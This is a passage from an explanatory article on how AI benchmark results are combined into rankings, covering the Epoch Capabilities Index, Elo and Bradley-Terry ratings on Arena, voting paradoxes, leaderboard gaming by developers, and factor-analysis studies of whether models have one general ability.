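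The data don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Whoever builds the scale has to choose two reference points, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model that scores 160 is ahead of GPT-5 by half as much as GPT-5 is ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

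In 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original fitting procedure with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best estimate. The published ECI is the average of that range, reported with a 90% credible interval, which contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model's assumptions are right. Scores close to 0% or 100% provide little information about capability, so an AI model now qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

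The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them, and intervals tend to be wider for models further from the anchors. In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, which still used the older method, the interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, with an ECI of 150, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, with an ECI of 162. For a small model from 2023 with an ECI of 54, it ran from 33 to 72.

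Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within a point and a half of each other in the same data, and their intervals overlapped almost entirely. Overlap alone doesn't show how uncertain the order of two models is. If the estimate of a benchmark's difficulty is wrong, it shifts the scores of all the models tested on it in the same direction, and much of that error cancels out when two of them are compared. The Bayesian version can account for this, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives direct comparison of models as one reason for the change.

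The new procedure's noise formula can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99% corresponds to a model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% corresponds to one 69 points above it. A perfect score is compatible with either, so the cut-off is partly arbitrary.

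### The trend since 2023

Because all the models are on one scale, ECI can show how quickly the best ones improve. Epoch AI separated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from other models and fitted a straight line to the record-setters in each group. The reasoning models have advanced by about 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024. The other models advanced by about 6 points a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 where the best model scores 20%, a year of progress at the faster rate would raise the expected score to about 50%, and a year at the slower rate would raise it to about 31%.

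The two lines mostly cover different periods. The line for other models runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model. The comparison therefore shows that progress became faster around the time reasoning models arrived, but not that reasoning caused it. Ho and colleagues had earlier built a method for detecting such accelerations automatically, but on simulated data with no acceleration, it gave false positives 38% of the time on average. They also point to separate evidence from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, in human working time. METR's data suggested that this length began doubling every four months in 2024 instead of every seven.

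Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took the record with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above what the earlier trend predicted. Extending the line from the September data to mid-November gives about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so Claude Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge. The comparison is approximate because the method changed.

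### One dimension by assumption

ECI would produce one capability score per model from any table of scores, even one in which coding skill was unrelated to legal skill. The single dimension is built into the equation, so the ranking is not evidence that a single general ability exists. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number "of course" can't cleanly capture what a model can do, and say they wanted to see whether the simplest possible version would be informative.

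The equation that puts models and benchmarks on one scale accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% among those with more than 25. Whether this is because the benchmarks measure one ability is a separate question, which depends on how their scores correlate. The inferred capabilities also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's task lengths, which weren't part of the fit, against a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is decent evidence of predictive validity, at least for software tasks. But the models in the comparison differ greatly in strength, and it is much easier to predict that GPT-5 will outperform GPT-4 than to predict which of two models released in the same month will do better.

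The choice of benchmarks creates the weights in ECI, although nobody sets them by hand. A field with ten published benchmarks has more influence than a field with one. If the makers of a coding benchmark published its two halves as separate benchmarks, coding would count about twice as much, even with the same questions. Ho and colleagues concede this and suggest working with individual questions instead, since splitting a benchmark would then make no difference. They think their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

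The Bayesian version adds another, less visible kind of weighting. It estimates a noise level for each benchmark, and benchmarks whose scores fall far from the curve get a high noise level and have less influence on the capability estimates. This is sensible when the deviations come from sloppy measurement. But a careful test of an unusual skill would also produce scores far from the curve, so the method may give the least influence to benchmarks that measure something the others miss.

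Specialised models can do badly on such a scale. DeepSeek Coder 33B, which was built for programming, and Yi-34B, a general model of almost the same size, came out on the same day in November 2023. In the September data, DeepSeek Coder 33B has an ECI of 96 and Yi-34B has 117. Someone who needed a small model for writing code in 2023 would have learned very little from that gap.

A model's score also depends on which tests it has been given. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their flattering results, and tries to limit the effect by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards. It also warns that open-weight models may be trained more aggressively towards the benchmarks, which would make the gap between them and proprietary models look too small. Epoch AI refits all the values together, so a model's score can change even when it has no new test results.

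The need for overlap also limits comparison between indices. Anthropic has its own version of ECI, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, too few results connect the internal and public data to compare the two sets of scores directly.

Ho and colleagues checked for these problems in several ways. On their original scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. When they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, the median was 0.54 and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the anchor benchmark made little difference. Relaxing the minimum number of tests per model gave similar overall results but produced more outliers, models with implausibly high or low estimates. These results support using ECI to track progress, where errors in individual models' estimates tend to cancel out, but they give less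 support for using it to compare two particular models.

Ho and colleagues also checked for gaming by estimating capability once from benchmarks that leading laboratories had publicised and once from benchmarks they hadn't. The publicised benchmarks gave estimates about 0.12 units higher, or roughly two months of progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so there was no clear sign of gaming. The check used only 19 benchmarks and averaged over all the models, though, so it could easily have missed a single developer that trained its models hard for the benchmarks.

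The code is public, so users who dislike the selection of benchmarks can change it. Ho and colleagues suggest refitting the index to a chosen set or giving more weight to the benchmarks that matter most for a given application. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does a version of this for a few fields.

### Whether ten points mean the same everywhere

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*. A degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, and Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. On this view, the distances between ECI scores come from the modelling assumptions, as the distances between IQ points do.

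Much of the objection is mathematically sound. If someone replaced every capability with an exponential function of itself and redrew each benchmark's curve to match, the predicted scores and the ranking would stay the same, but a steady rise in capability would become an accelerating one. The decision to give every benchmark a logistic curve rules this out. Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines that stop at 0% and 100%, and these fitted the scores about equally well. The ranking therefore doesn't seem to depend on the exact shape of the curve, but the scores can't show which shape is correct.

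Epoch AI acknowledges that other quantities people care about may not rise linearly with ECI. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's task length, so steady gains in ECI corresponded to exponential growth in task length. The index can also differ from users' impressions. In an extended dataset, Ho and colleagues found that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had been less impressed by it. They suggest that the many releases in between made the later jump feel smaller, or that sparse early data distorted the model's estimates. A third possibility, which the scores alone can't rule out, is that a unit at the bottom of the scale doesn't represent the same gain in capability as a unit at the top.

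The dispute matters most for claims about the rate of progress, such as 14 points a year compared with 6. It matters much less to a buyer, who can convert each model's estimated capability into an expected score on a particular benchmark and compare those scores.

### Equal capability, opposite residuals

An expected score is only what a typical model of that capability would get. A model's residual is its actual score minus its expected score. Two invented models, P and Q, illustrate how much the residual can matter. Both have a capability of 160, and both tests have a slope of 0.1.

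| Test | Difficulty | Expected score | P's score | P's residual | Q's score | Q's residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 150 | 73% | 85% | +12 | 61% | −12 |
| Contract law | 170 | 27% | 15% | −12 | 39% | +12 |

With the difficulties and slopes given, a capability of 160 best fits each model's scores. P does better in coding and worse in law than that capability predicts, Q does the reverse, and for each model the two differences cancel out. The models would tie in a ranking by capability, but Q gets more than twice as many legal tasks right as P. To go from 15% to 39% on the law test through general capability alone, a model would need about 13 more points, or nearly a year of progress at the recent rate.

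Real models with similar overall scores can perform differently on individual tests. In the data behind *Interpreting ECI*, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning and o3-mini at medium effort have nearly identical capability scores, both about 138.6, but on OTIS Mock AIME, Claude scored 40% and o3-mini scored 64%. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests working out where pictures were taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher overall than Claude Fable 5.1 but did worse in software engineering.

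Ho and colleagues' predictions typically miss the actual score by about ten percentage points. On the benchmark from the first example, models at 164 and 166 have expected scores only 3 percentage points apart. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the lower-ranked model would score higher about four times in ten. For models at 150 and 160, the expected gap is 23 percentage points, and the lower-ranked model would score higher only about one time in twenty. A large difference in ECI is therefore a good guide to which model will do better on most tasks, but a small difference at the top of the ranking is little help in predicting the result on any single task. The charts in *Interpreting ECI* can make predictions for individual models look more certain than they are, because the shaded bands show the uncertainty about the average score at a given capability, and individual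 models can fall well outside them.

A user with one kind of work needs the expected score plus the residual, but the index reports only the capability used to calculate the expected score. A single large residual may come from luck, a favourable harness or training on similar questions. It is more believable as a sign of specialisation if it recurs on several tests of the same kind, and Ho and colleagues call the pattern they found only weak evidence of specialisation. When nobody has tested the models on anything like the user's work, the best guess for each residual is zero, and it is reasonable to choose the model with the highest capability.

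## Rankings built from ranks, wins and votes

Weighted averages and latent scales depend on the size of the scores. Rankings built from ranks, wins or votes use only their order, so their makers don't have to decide whether ten points on a physics test equal ten points on a law test. But a narrow win counts as much as a large one, and a model's position can depend on which other models are in the table.

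### Mean rank and win rate

The simplest method is to rank the models on each benchmark and average the ranks. Another is to calculate each model's win rate, the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins. HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, originally used win rates. With m models and no ties, a model whose mean rank is r wins (m − r) / (m − 1) of its comparisons, so the two methods produce the same order.

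Suppose model A beats model B by one point on three benchmarks and loses by 30 points on two others. B's average score is 11.4 points higher, but A has the better mean rank. If the 30-point gaps come from an unusual scoring rule, the ranks are probably the safer summary, because rescaling a benchmark's scores doesn't change their order. If the gaps reflect real differences in the work, B is much better, and A's three narrow wins could be luck.

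### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Win rates are unfair if some models face stronger opponents than others. Rating systems correct for this by estimating every model's strength from the results of its matches. On the usual scale, the expected result of a match between A and B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

| Rating gap | Expected share of wins for the higher-rated model |
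|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

This is the same S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, with an opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Both the Elo system, which comes from chess, and the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, use this formula. Elo updates the ratings after every match, so they depend on the order of the matches. Bradley–Terry takes all the results together and finds the ratings that make them most likely. Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote and was then called Chatbot Arena, switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, though many people still call its ratings Elo ratings. It had collected more than 130,000 votes by the time of the switch, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that the change made the ratings significantly more stable.

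If A wins 64% of its matches against B, and C wins 76% of its matches against B, the rating model puts A 100 points above B and C 200 points above B. It then predicts that C would beat A 64% of the time, even if the two have never met. This saves a lot of testing, but the prediction depends on the assumption that strength is a single quantity.

A rating gap reflects how often one model beats another, not by how much. If model A wins 64% of votes against model B, A could be slightly better at everything, with inconsistent judges, or far better on 64% of the tasks and far worse on the rest. In the second case, B would be the better choice for someone whose work falls in the remaining 36%. Small gaps also mean little. In sample output from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public ranking code, seven well-known models from 2025 lie within about 18 points of each other. On the usual scale, the highest of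 the seven would beat the lowest in only about 53% of votes.

### Benchmarks as voters

Combining rankings is an old problem in the theory of elections. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate. Suppose three benchmarks rank three models like this:

| Place | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
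|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Model A can beat model B on two of three benchmarks while B beats C on two and C beats A on two. Each benchmark ranks the models in a consistent order, but the majority results form a cycle, so whichever model someone picks, another beats it on two of the three benchmarks. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent such a cycle. It would give the three models equal ratings and predict a 50% chance of winning for each side in every pairing, although one side wins two matches out of three.

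Such cycles also occur in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined the 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test, using measures of accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. A buyer facing a cycle can't find the best model by counting votes, and has to decide whether accuracy, speed or brevity matters most.

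In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid all problems of this kind. In terms of benchmarks, suppose there are at least three models and at least two benchmarks, and that a rule must turn any possible set of benchmark rankings into one consistent overall ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If every benchmark ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
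- No single benchmark decides the order of every pair of models regardless of the others.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders those two, not on where other models finish.

Majority voting meets all three conditions but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Mean rank and win rate always produce a ranking, but they break the last condition, usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

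For example, model A beats model B on three of five benchmarks, so A leads with a mean rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then someone adds model C, which is worse than B on all five.

| | Benchmarks 1–3 | Benchmarks 4–5 | Mean rank of A | Mean rank of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A, B | B, A | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| After | A, B, C | B, C, A | 1.8 | 1.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B on three benchmarks. Bradley–Terry ratings would also put B first, because they rank models by total wins when every pair is compared equally often, and B now has seven wins to A's six. C may be relevant to comparing A and B, as a defender of mean rank could argue, because its results suggest that A's two losses to B were by wider margins than its three wins. But readers could see those margins directly in the scores, and nobody chose C to measure them. A developer could also push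 A further down by releasing several models like C.

*Beyond Arrow* also has a real example of this. On high-school world history, the researchers ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and answer length, then added Llama-2. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, which fell from third place to fifth as Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 moved above it. Similar flips occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

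### How often this matters

Arrow's theorem implies that any rule for combining rankings will have problems with some possible set of results, but the results on a particular leaderboard may not cause any. If all the benchmarks rank the models in the same order, every sensible rule gives that order.

Zhang and Hardt measured how the risk grows as benchmarks disagree, using eleven win-rate leaderboards that cover language, code and image generation. For each one, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models that would change their order most when added. The more the tasks on a leaderboard disagreed about the models, the more the order could change, with a correlation of 0.50 or 0.61 depending on the measure of change. On more than half of the leaderboards, a top model could move by at least half the length of the top group. However, seven of the eleven leaderboards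 had only 26 models, so half the length of their top group was about two places. These results are also worst cases, and the models actually added to leaderboards disrupt the order much less.

Averages of scores don't depend on which other models are present, so Zhang and Hardt tested seven such averages differently. They calculated the effect of replacing part of each task's answer key with random answers, without running the models again. This replacement shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order, which has the same effect as lowering the task's weight. The correlation with disagreement was even stronger, at 0.77 or 0.96. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, one of the 100 models studied could move about 45 places even when every task kept at least half of its original answers.

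A leaderboard that uses one task, or a hundred copies of it, can be perfectly stable, but it measures performance on only that task. Instability partly results from testing different abilities, and it is a sign that the models' order depends on which abilities count.

*Beyond Arrow* looks for conditions under which majority voting works. The best known, single-peakedness, holds when the models can be arranged along a line, for instance from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each voter has a favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction. Of any three models on such a line, no voter can put the middle one last. In the cycle above, each model comes last once, so no such line exists. When the condition holds and the number of voters is odd, majority voting gives a consistent ranking, and adding a model can't change the order of two others.

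The measures used as voters don't have to rank the same model first. On MMLU's questions about human ageing, a newer version of GPT-4 ranked first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on speed and an older GPT-4 on answer length. The rankings were still single-peaked, with the older GPT-4 in the middle, and it beat each of the others on two of the three measures.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures. Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 41% of the combinations. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The result depended heavily on the measures used. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but in only 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. The randomly drawn groups had three to five models, and conditions such as single-peakedness failed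 more often in larger groups, so a leaderboard with hundreds of models would probably do worse. The votes also came from different measures on one subject rather than from different benchmarks. Voting across benchmarks that nearly all line up along one dimension would also rarely produce cycles.

When no consistent ranking exists, the researchers recommend looking for a model that beats every other in a majority of comparisons. If there isn't one, they shortlist the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks. Forty gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models. A buyer may find a shortlist more useful than a ranking that hides conflicting comparisons.

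### Resistance to gaming

Win rates partly make up for their dependence on other models by limiting how much a developer can gain from training a model on a benchmark's own questions. Such training can raise the model's score on that benchmark enormously. An average includes the whole increase, while a win rate counts it as first place on that benchmark at most.

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, estimated the size of this effect. They assumed that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on that task and changes neither its scores on other tasks nor its competitors' scores. They then calculated, for each model, how many tasks a developer would have to train it on to reach the top of the leaderboard.

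| Method | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 28% of tasks | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Majority voting | 51% | 50% |
| Win rate | 78% | 92% |

These results are for a typical model. A model already near the top needs far fewer tasks under any method, and its developer has the most to gain. The researchers also proved that finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under win rates, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This offers little protection in practice, because they could solve the problem exactly for both leaderboards.

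HELM first ranked models by win rate because its tests used different kinds of scores, but its 2025 version, HELM Capabilities, uses average scores. Gordienko and colleagues attribute the change to two problems with win rates: they depend on which models are in the comparison, and they react to very small differences in score. Using averages fixed both problems but made the ranking easier to game.

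### When people vote

Arena ranks models by people's votes instead of benchmark scores. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one before seeing the models' names. The Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Because visitors choose the prompts, new questions arrive every day and the test can't saturate the way a fixed set of questions does. But people vote for the answer they like, which isn't always the one that would have helped most.

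Voters may respond to an answer's style as well as its content. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, began to offer ratings that adjust for an answer's length and its number of headings, bold phrases and lists (LMSYS, 2024). The method adds these features to the formula and estimates how differences in each affect the vote. A model's rating then estimates how often it would win if both answers had the same style. The adjustment is imperfect, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it explains more.

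Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two further biases that the site found in a new source of votes in 2026. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena now corrects for both on several leaderboards.

The mix of prompts matters as much as the voters' taste. Suppose model A wins 70% of coding prompts against B but only 40% of writing prompts. If coding makes up 30% of the prompts, A wins 49% of votes overall. If coding makes up 40%, A wins 52% and moves ahead. The mix can shift like this unintentionally. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons, which had longer and harder prompts and more coding. Since November 2025 it has also had separate leaderboards for eight occupational fields, including law and medicine, and one for expert-level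 prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. For a lawyer, the legal leaderboard is clearly a better guide than the overall one, though its ratings are less certain because they rest on fewer votes.

Developers can also influence the result by choosing what to submit. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version on Arena wasn't the one people could download. Arena said in a statement published by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the downloadable version and tightened its rules.

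A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem was much wider. They combined records of two million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before that release. Developers could see the private scores and publish only the model they preferred. The highest of several uncertain measurements is usually too high, so this practice inflates ratings even if all the variants are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

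In its reply, Arena pointed out that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, and that any developer could submit several variants. It estimated that private testing added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrank to zero as new votes came in. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger but inconsistent gains from its simulation, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

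The two sides disagree partly because they measured different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena's position, simulated identical submissions, so any gain came from luck. Singh and colleagues assumed that the variants differed, which is more realistic for a developer choosing between 27 of them. Arena is right that gains from luck disappear with fresh votes, but a variant's real advantage with voters remains. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but users benefit only if what wins votes on Arena is also what they need.

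Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. In their experiment, training a model on such data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts similar to Arena's. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would produce the same gain. Both sides have an interest in the matter, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena's *FAQ* says that the site sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

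Arena has since changed some of its practices. In September 2025 it began to mark a privately tested model's rating as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version, and to remove votes from users with abnormal voting patterns. It also keeps a public list of retired models. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several private variants and see the results without publishing them, although Singh and colleagues had asked for all scores to be permanent and public. Waiting for public votes deals with scores that were high by luck, but developers can still select the variant that voters like best.

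In June 2026 the site launched Agent Arena, which ranks models partly by what users do while an agent works for them, such as downloading the resulting file or asking for another attempt. These signals arguably reflect task fit better than a vote between two answers, but they have to be defined carefully. The original measure of how well a model responds to corrections gave no credit to models that needed none, so Arena had to revise it in September.

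### Specialists and safe defaults

Counting wins favours one kind of model over another, even with honest entries and perfect measurement. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) studied TabArena, a benchmark with 27 models and 51 datasets. The models make predictions from tables of data, such as the price of a house from its size and location. They aren't language models, and they are usually fitted to each dataset separately.

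The researchers added an imaginary model that came sixth on every dataset, and it took first place in the Elo ranking. A second imaginary model came first on some datasets and last on all the others. Even when it came first on more than half of the datasets, it missed the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five main measures.

With the imaginary model included there are 28 models, so a model in sixth place beats 22 of its 27 opponents, or 81%. A model that is first on 55% of the datasets and last on the rest wins only 55% of its comparisons. Only the harmonic mean rank, which gives extra credit for very high places, rated that model well. It would score about 1.8 by that measure, where lower is better, and the model that is always sixth would score 6.

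Real models showed a similar pattern. Nine of the 27 beat every other model by a statistically significant margin on at least one dataset. Some of these specialists, such as CatBoost, did badly on many other datasets. RealMLP rarely did badly and led the ranking when TabArena first appeared, but it was never the sole best model in this analysis and matched the best on only two datasets.

The arithmetic applies to language models too, because it depends only on ranks. But specialists are rarer among language models, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on many others. A model that ranks first on half the benchmarks and last on the rest would be very unusual. Milder cases exist, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led on command-line work but finished well behind overall.

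Tschalzev and colleagues would keep the usual rankings, which they consider well suited to finding robust defaults. Someone who has to pick one model for varied and unpredictable work, with no time to test it, should probably prefer the one that always comes sixth. Ranks alone don't show whether sixth place is slightly or far behind first, so the buyer should check the scores as well. For a new dataset, the researchers suggest starting with a model that rarely fails, then trying those that most often match the best, and finally testing the specialists in case the data suits one of them.

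## Do benchmark scores reflect one ability or several?

A single score makes most sense if the benchmarks behind it mostly measure the same thing. Epoch AI checked how closely benchmarks agree by comparing how pairs of them rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as another coding test would.

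Benchmarks with these correlations can still order many pairs of models differently. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.73 put about 23% of model pairs in opposite orders. The figure is 20% at 0.79 and 25% at 0.68. The correlations are also rough, since some pairs of benchmarks may have had as few as five models in common. Epoch AI warns that wide gaps between release dates raise the correlations, because a model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on nearly any test.

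Psychologists found the same pattern in people's test scores more than a century ago and developed factor analysis to study it. Researchers use the method to look for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain why scores on many tests correlate. When one quantity accounts for most of the shared variation, they call it a general factor.

### How factor analysis works

Suppose many models take two coding tests and two law tests, and their scores correlate like this:

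| | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Law 1 | Law 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coding 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Law 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Law 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

All the tests agree to some extent, but tests of the same kind agree more. The analysis first rescales every test to have a variance of 1, so there are 4 units of variance in total. It then looks for the weighted sum of the four scores that differs most between models. In this example, that sum gives all four tests the same weight. The variance it accounts for, called its eigenvalue, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3, or 75% of the total. (Adding up a row gives the eigenvalue only because every row here has the same sum.)

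The second component is the weighted sum that varies most across models while being uncorrelated with the first. It adds the coding scores and subtracts the law scores. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6, or 15% of the total. The last two components compare the coding tests with each other and the law tests with each other.

| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance | Loadings of the coding tests | Loadings of the law tests |
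|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 75% | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Second | 0.6 | 15% | 0.39, 0.39 | −0.39, −0.39 |
| Third | 0.2 | 5% | 0.32, −0.32 | 0, 0 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | 5% | 0, 0 | 0.32, −0.32 |

A loading is the correlation between a test and a component. Its square is the share of the test's variance that the component accounts for, so the first component accounts for 75% of each test's variance and the second for 15%. All four tests load positively on the first component, which therefore looks like general ability. The second separates models that are better at coding from models that are better at law.

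Strictly speaking, these are principal components, which divide up all the variance, including variance due to chance. Factor analysis sets aside the variance unique to each test and divides up only the rest. Published percentages can refer to total variance or to shared variance, so they often aren't comparable.

Four tests produce four components, so researchers need a rule for how many to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, which is the variance of a single test. Parallel analysis generates random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than expected from the random scores. Other rules keep enough components to reach some share of the variance, or weigh how well a statistical model fits against how simple it is.

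In the example, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis both keep one component, while a 90% threshold keeps two. The difference between coding and law is real, because it is built into the correlations, but the first two rules would discard it even with data from a million models. Its eigenvalue would still be 0.6, below the cutoff of about 1 that both rules would apply. A strong first component leaves little variance for any other component to reach that cutoff.

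The rule can therefore be correct to return "one factor" even when that result is a poor guide for a law firm choosing a model. In this example, a model's average on the coding tests accounts for only 44% of the variance in its average on the law tests. If scores follow a bell curve, then for any two models picked at random, the one that scores higher on coding will score lower on law about 27% of the time.

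### The case for one number

Large studies of real models have found a strong first factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied 591 models on twelve tests. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

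Ilić and Gignac also estimated that the general factor accounted for 94% of the variance in an overall score. This is much higher than 66% because specific strengths partly cancel out in a total, while the general factor adds up across tests. An average over a broad set of benchmarks can therefore be an excellent measure of whatever they have in common, even if each benchmark is a mediocre measure on its own.

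Such an average also predicts scores on benchmarks it doesn't include. Zhu averaged eleven benchmarks and used the result to predict scores on a twelfth, which tests economically useful work. The average accounted for 77% of the variance in those scores. This makes it useful to a buyer who knows nothing else about the models.

### Why studies count one factor, three or eight

Other researchers have found more than one factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) kept five factors in a study of 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. Kearns also reran the method of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), who used principal components of benchmark scores to predict models'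 performance on other tasks. Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, however, Krakauer (2026) found one factor that accounted for 90% of the variance, though with only 19 models and five benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule | Factors kept | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (history) | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity (Hull method) | 3 | 82% (all three) |
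| Ilić and Gignac (history) | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% of total (general factor) |
| Ruan and colleagues' method (history), rerun by Kearns | 4,395 | 18 at a time | Number set beforehand | 5 | At least 73% of total (first) |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 | 72% of shared (first) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% of total |
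| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser's rule | 1 | 90% of total |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a variance threshold | 8 | – |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 79% of total |

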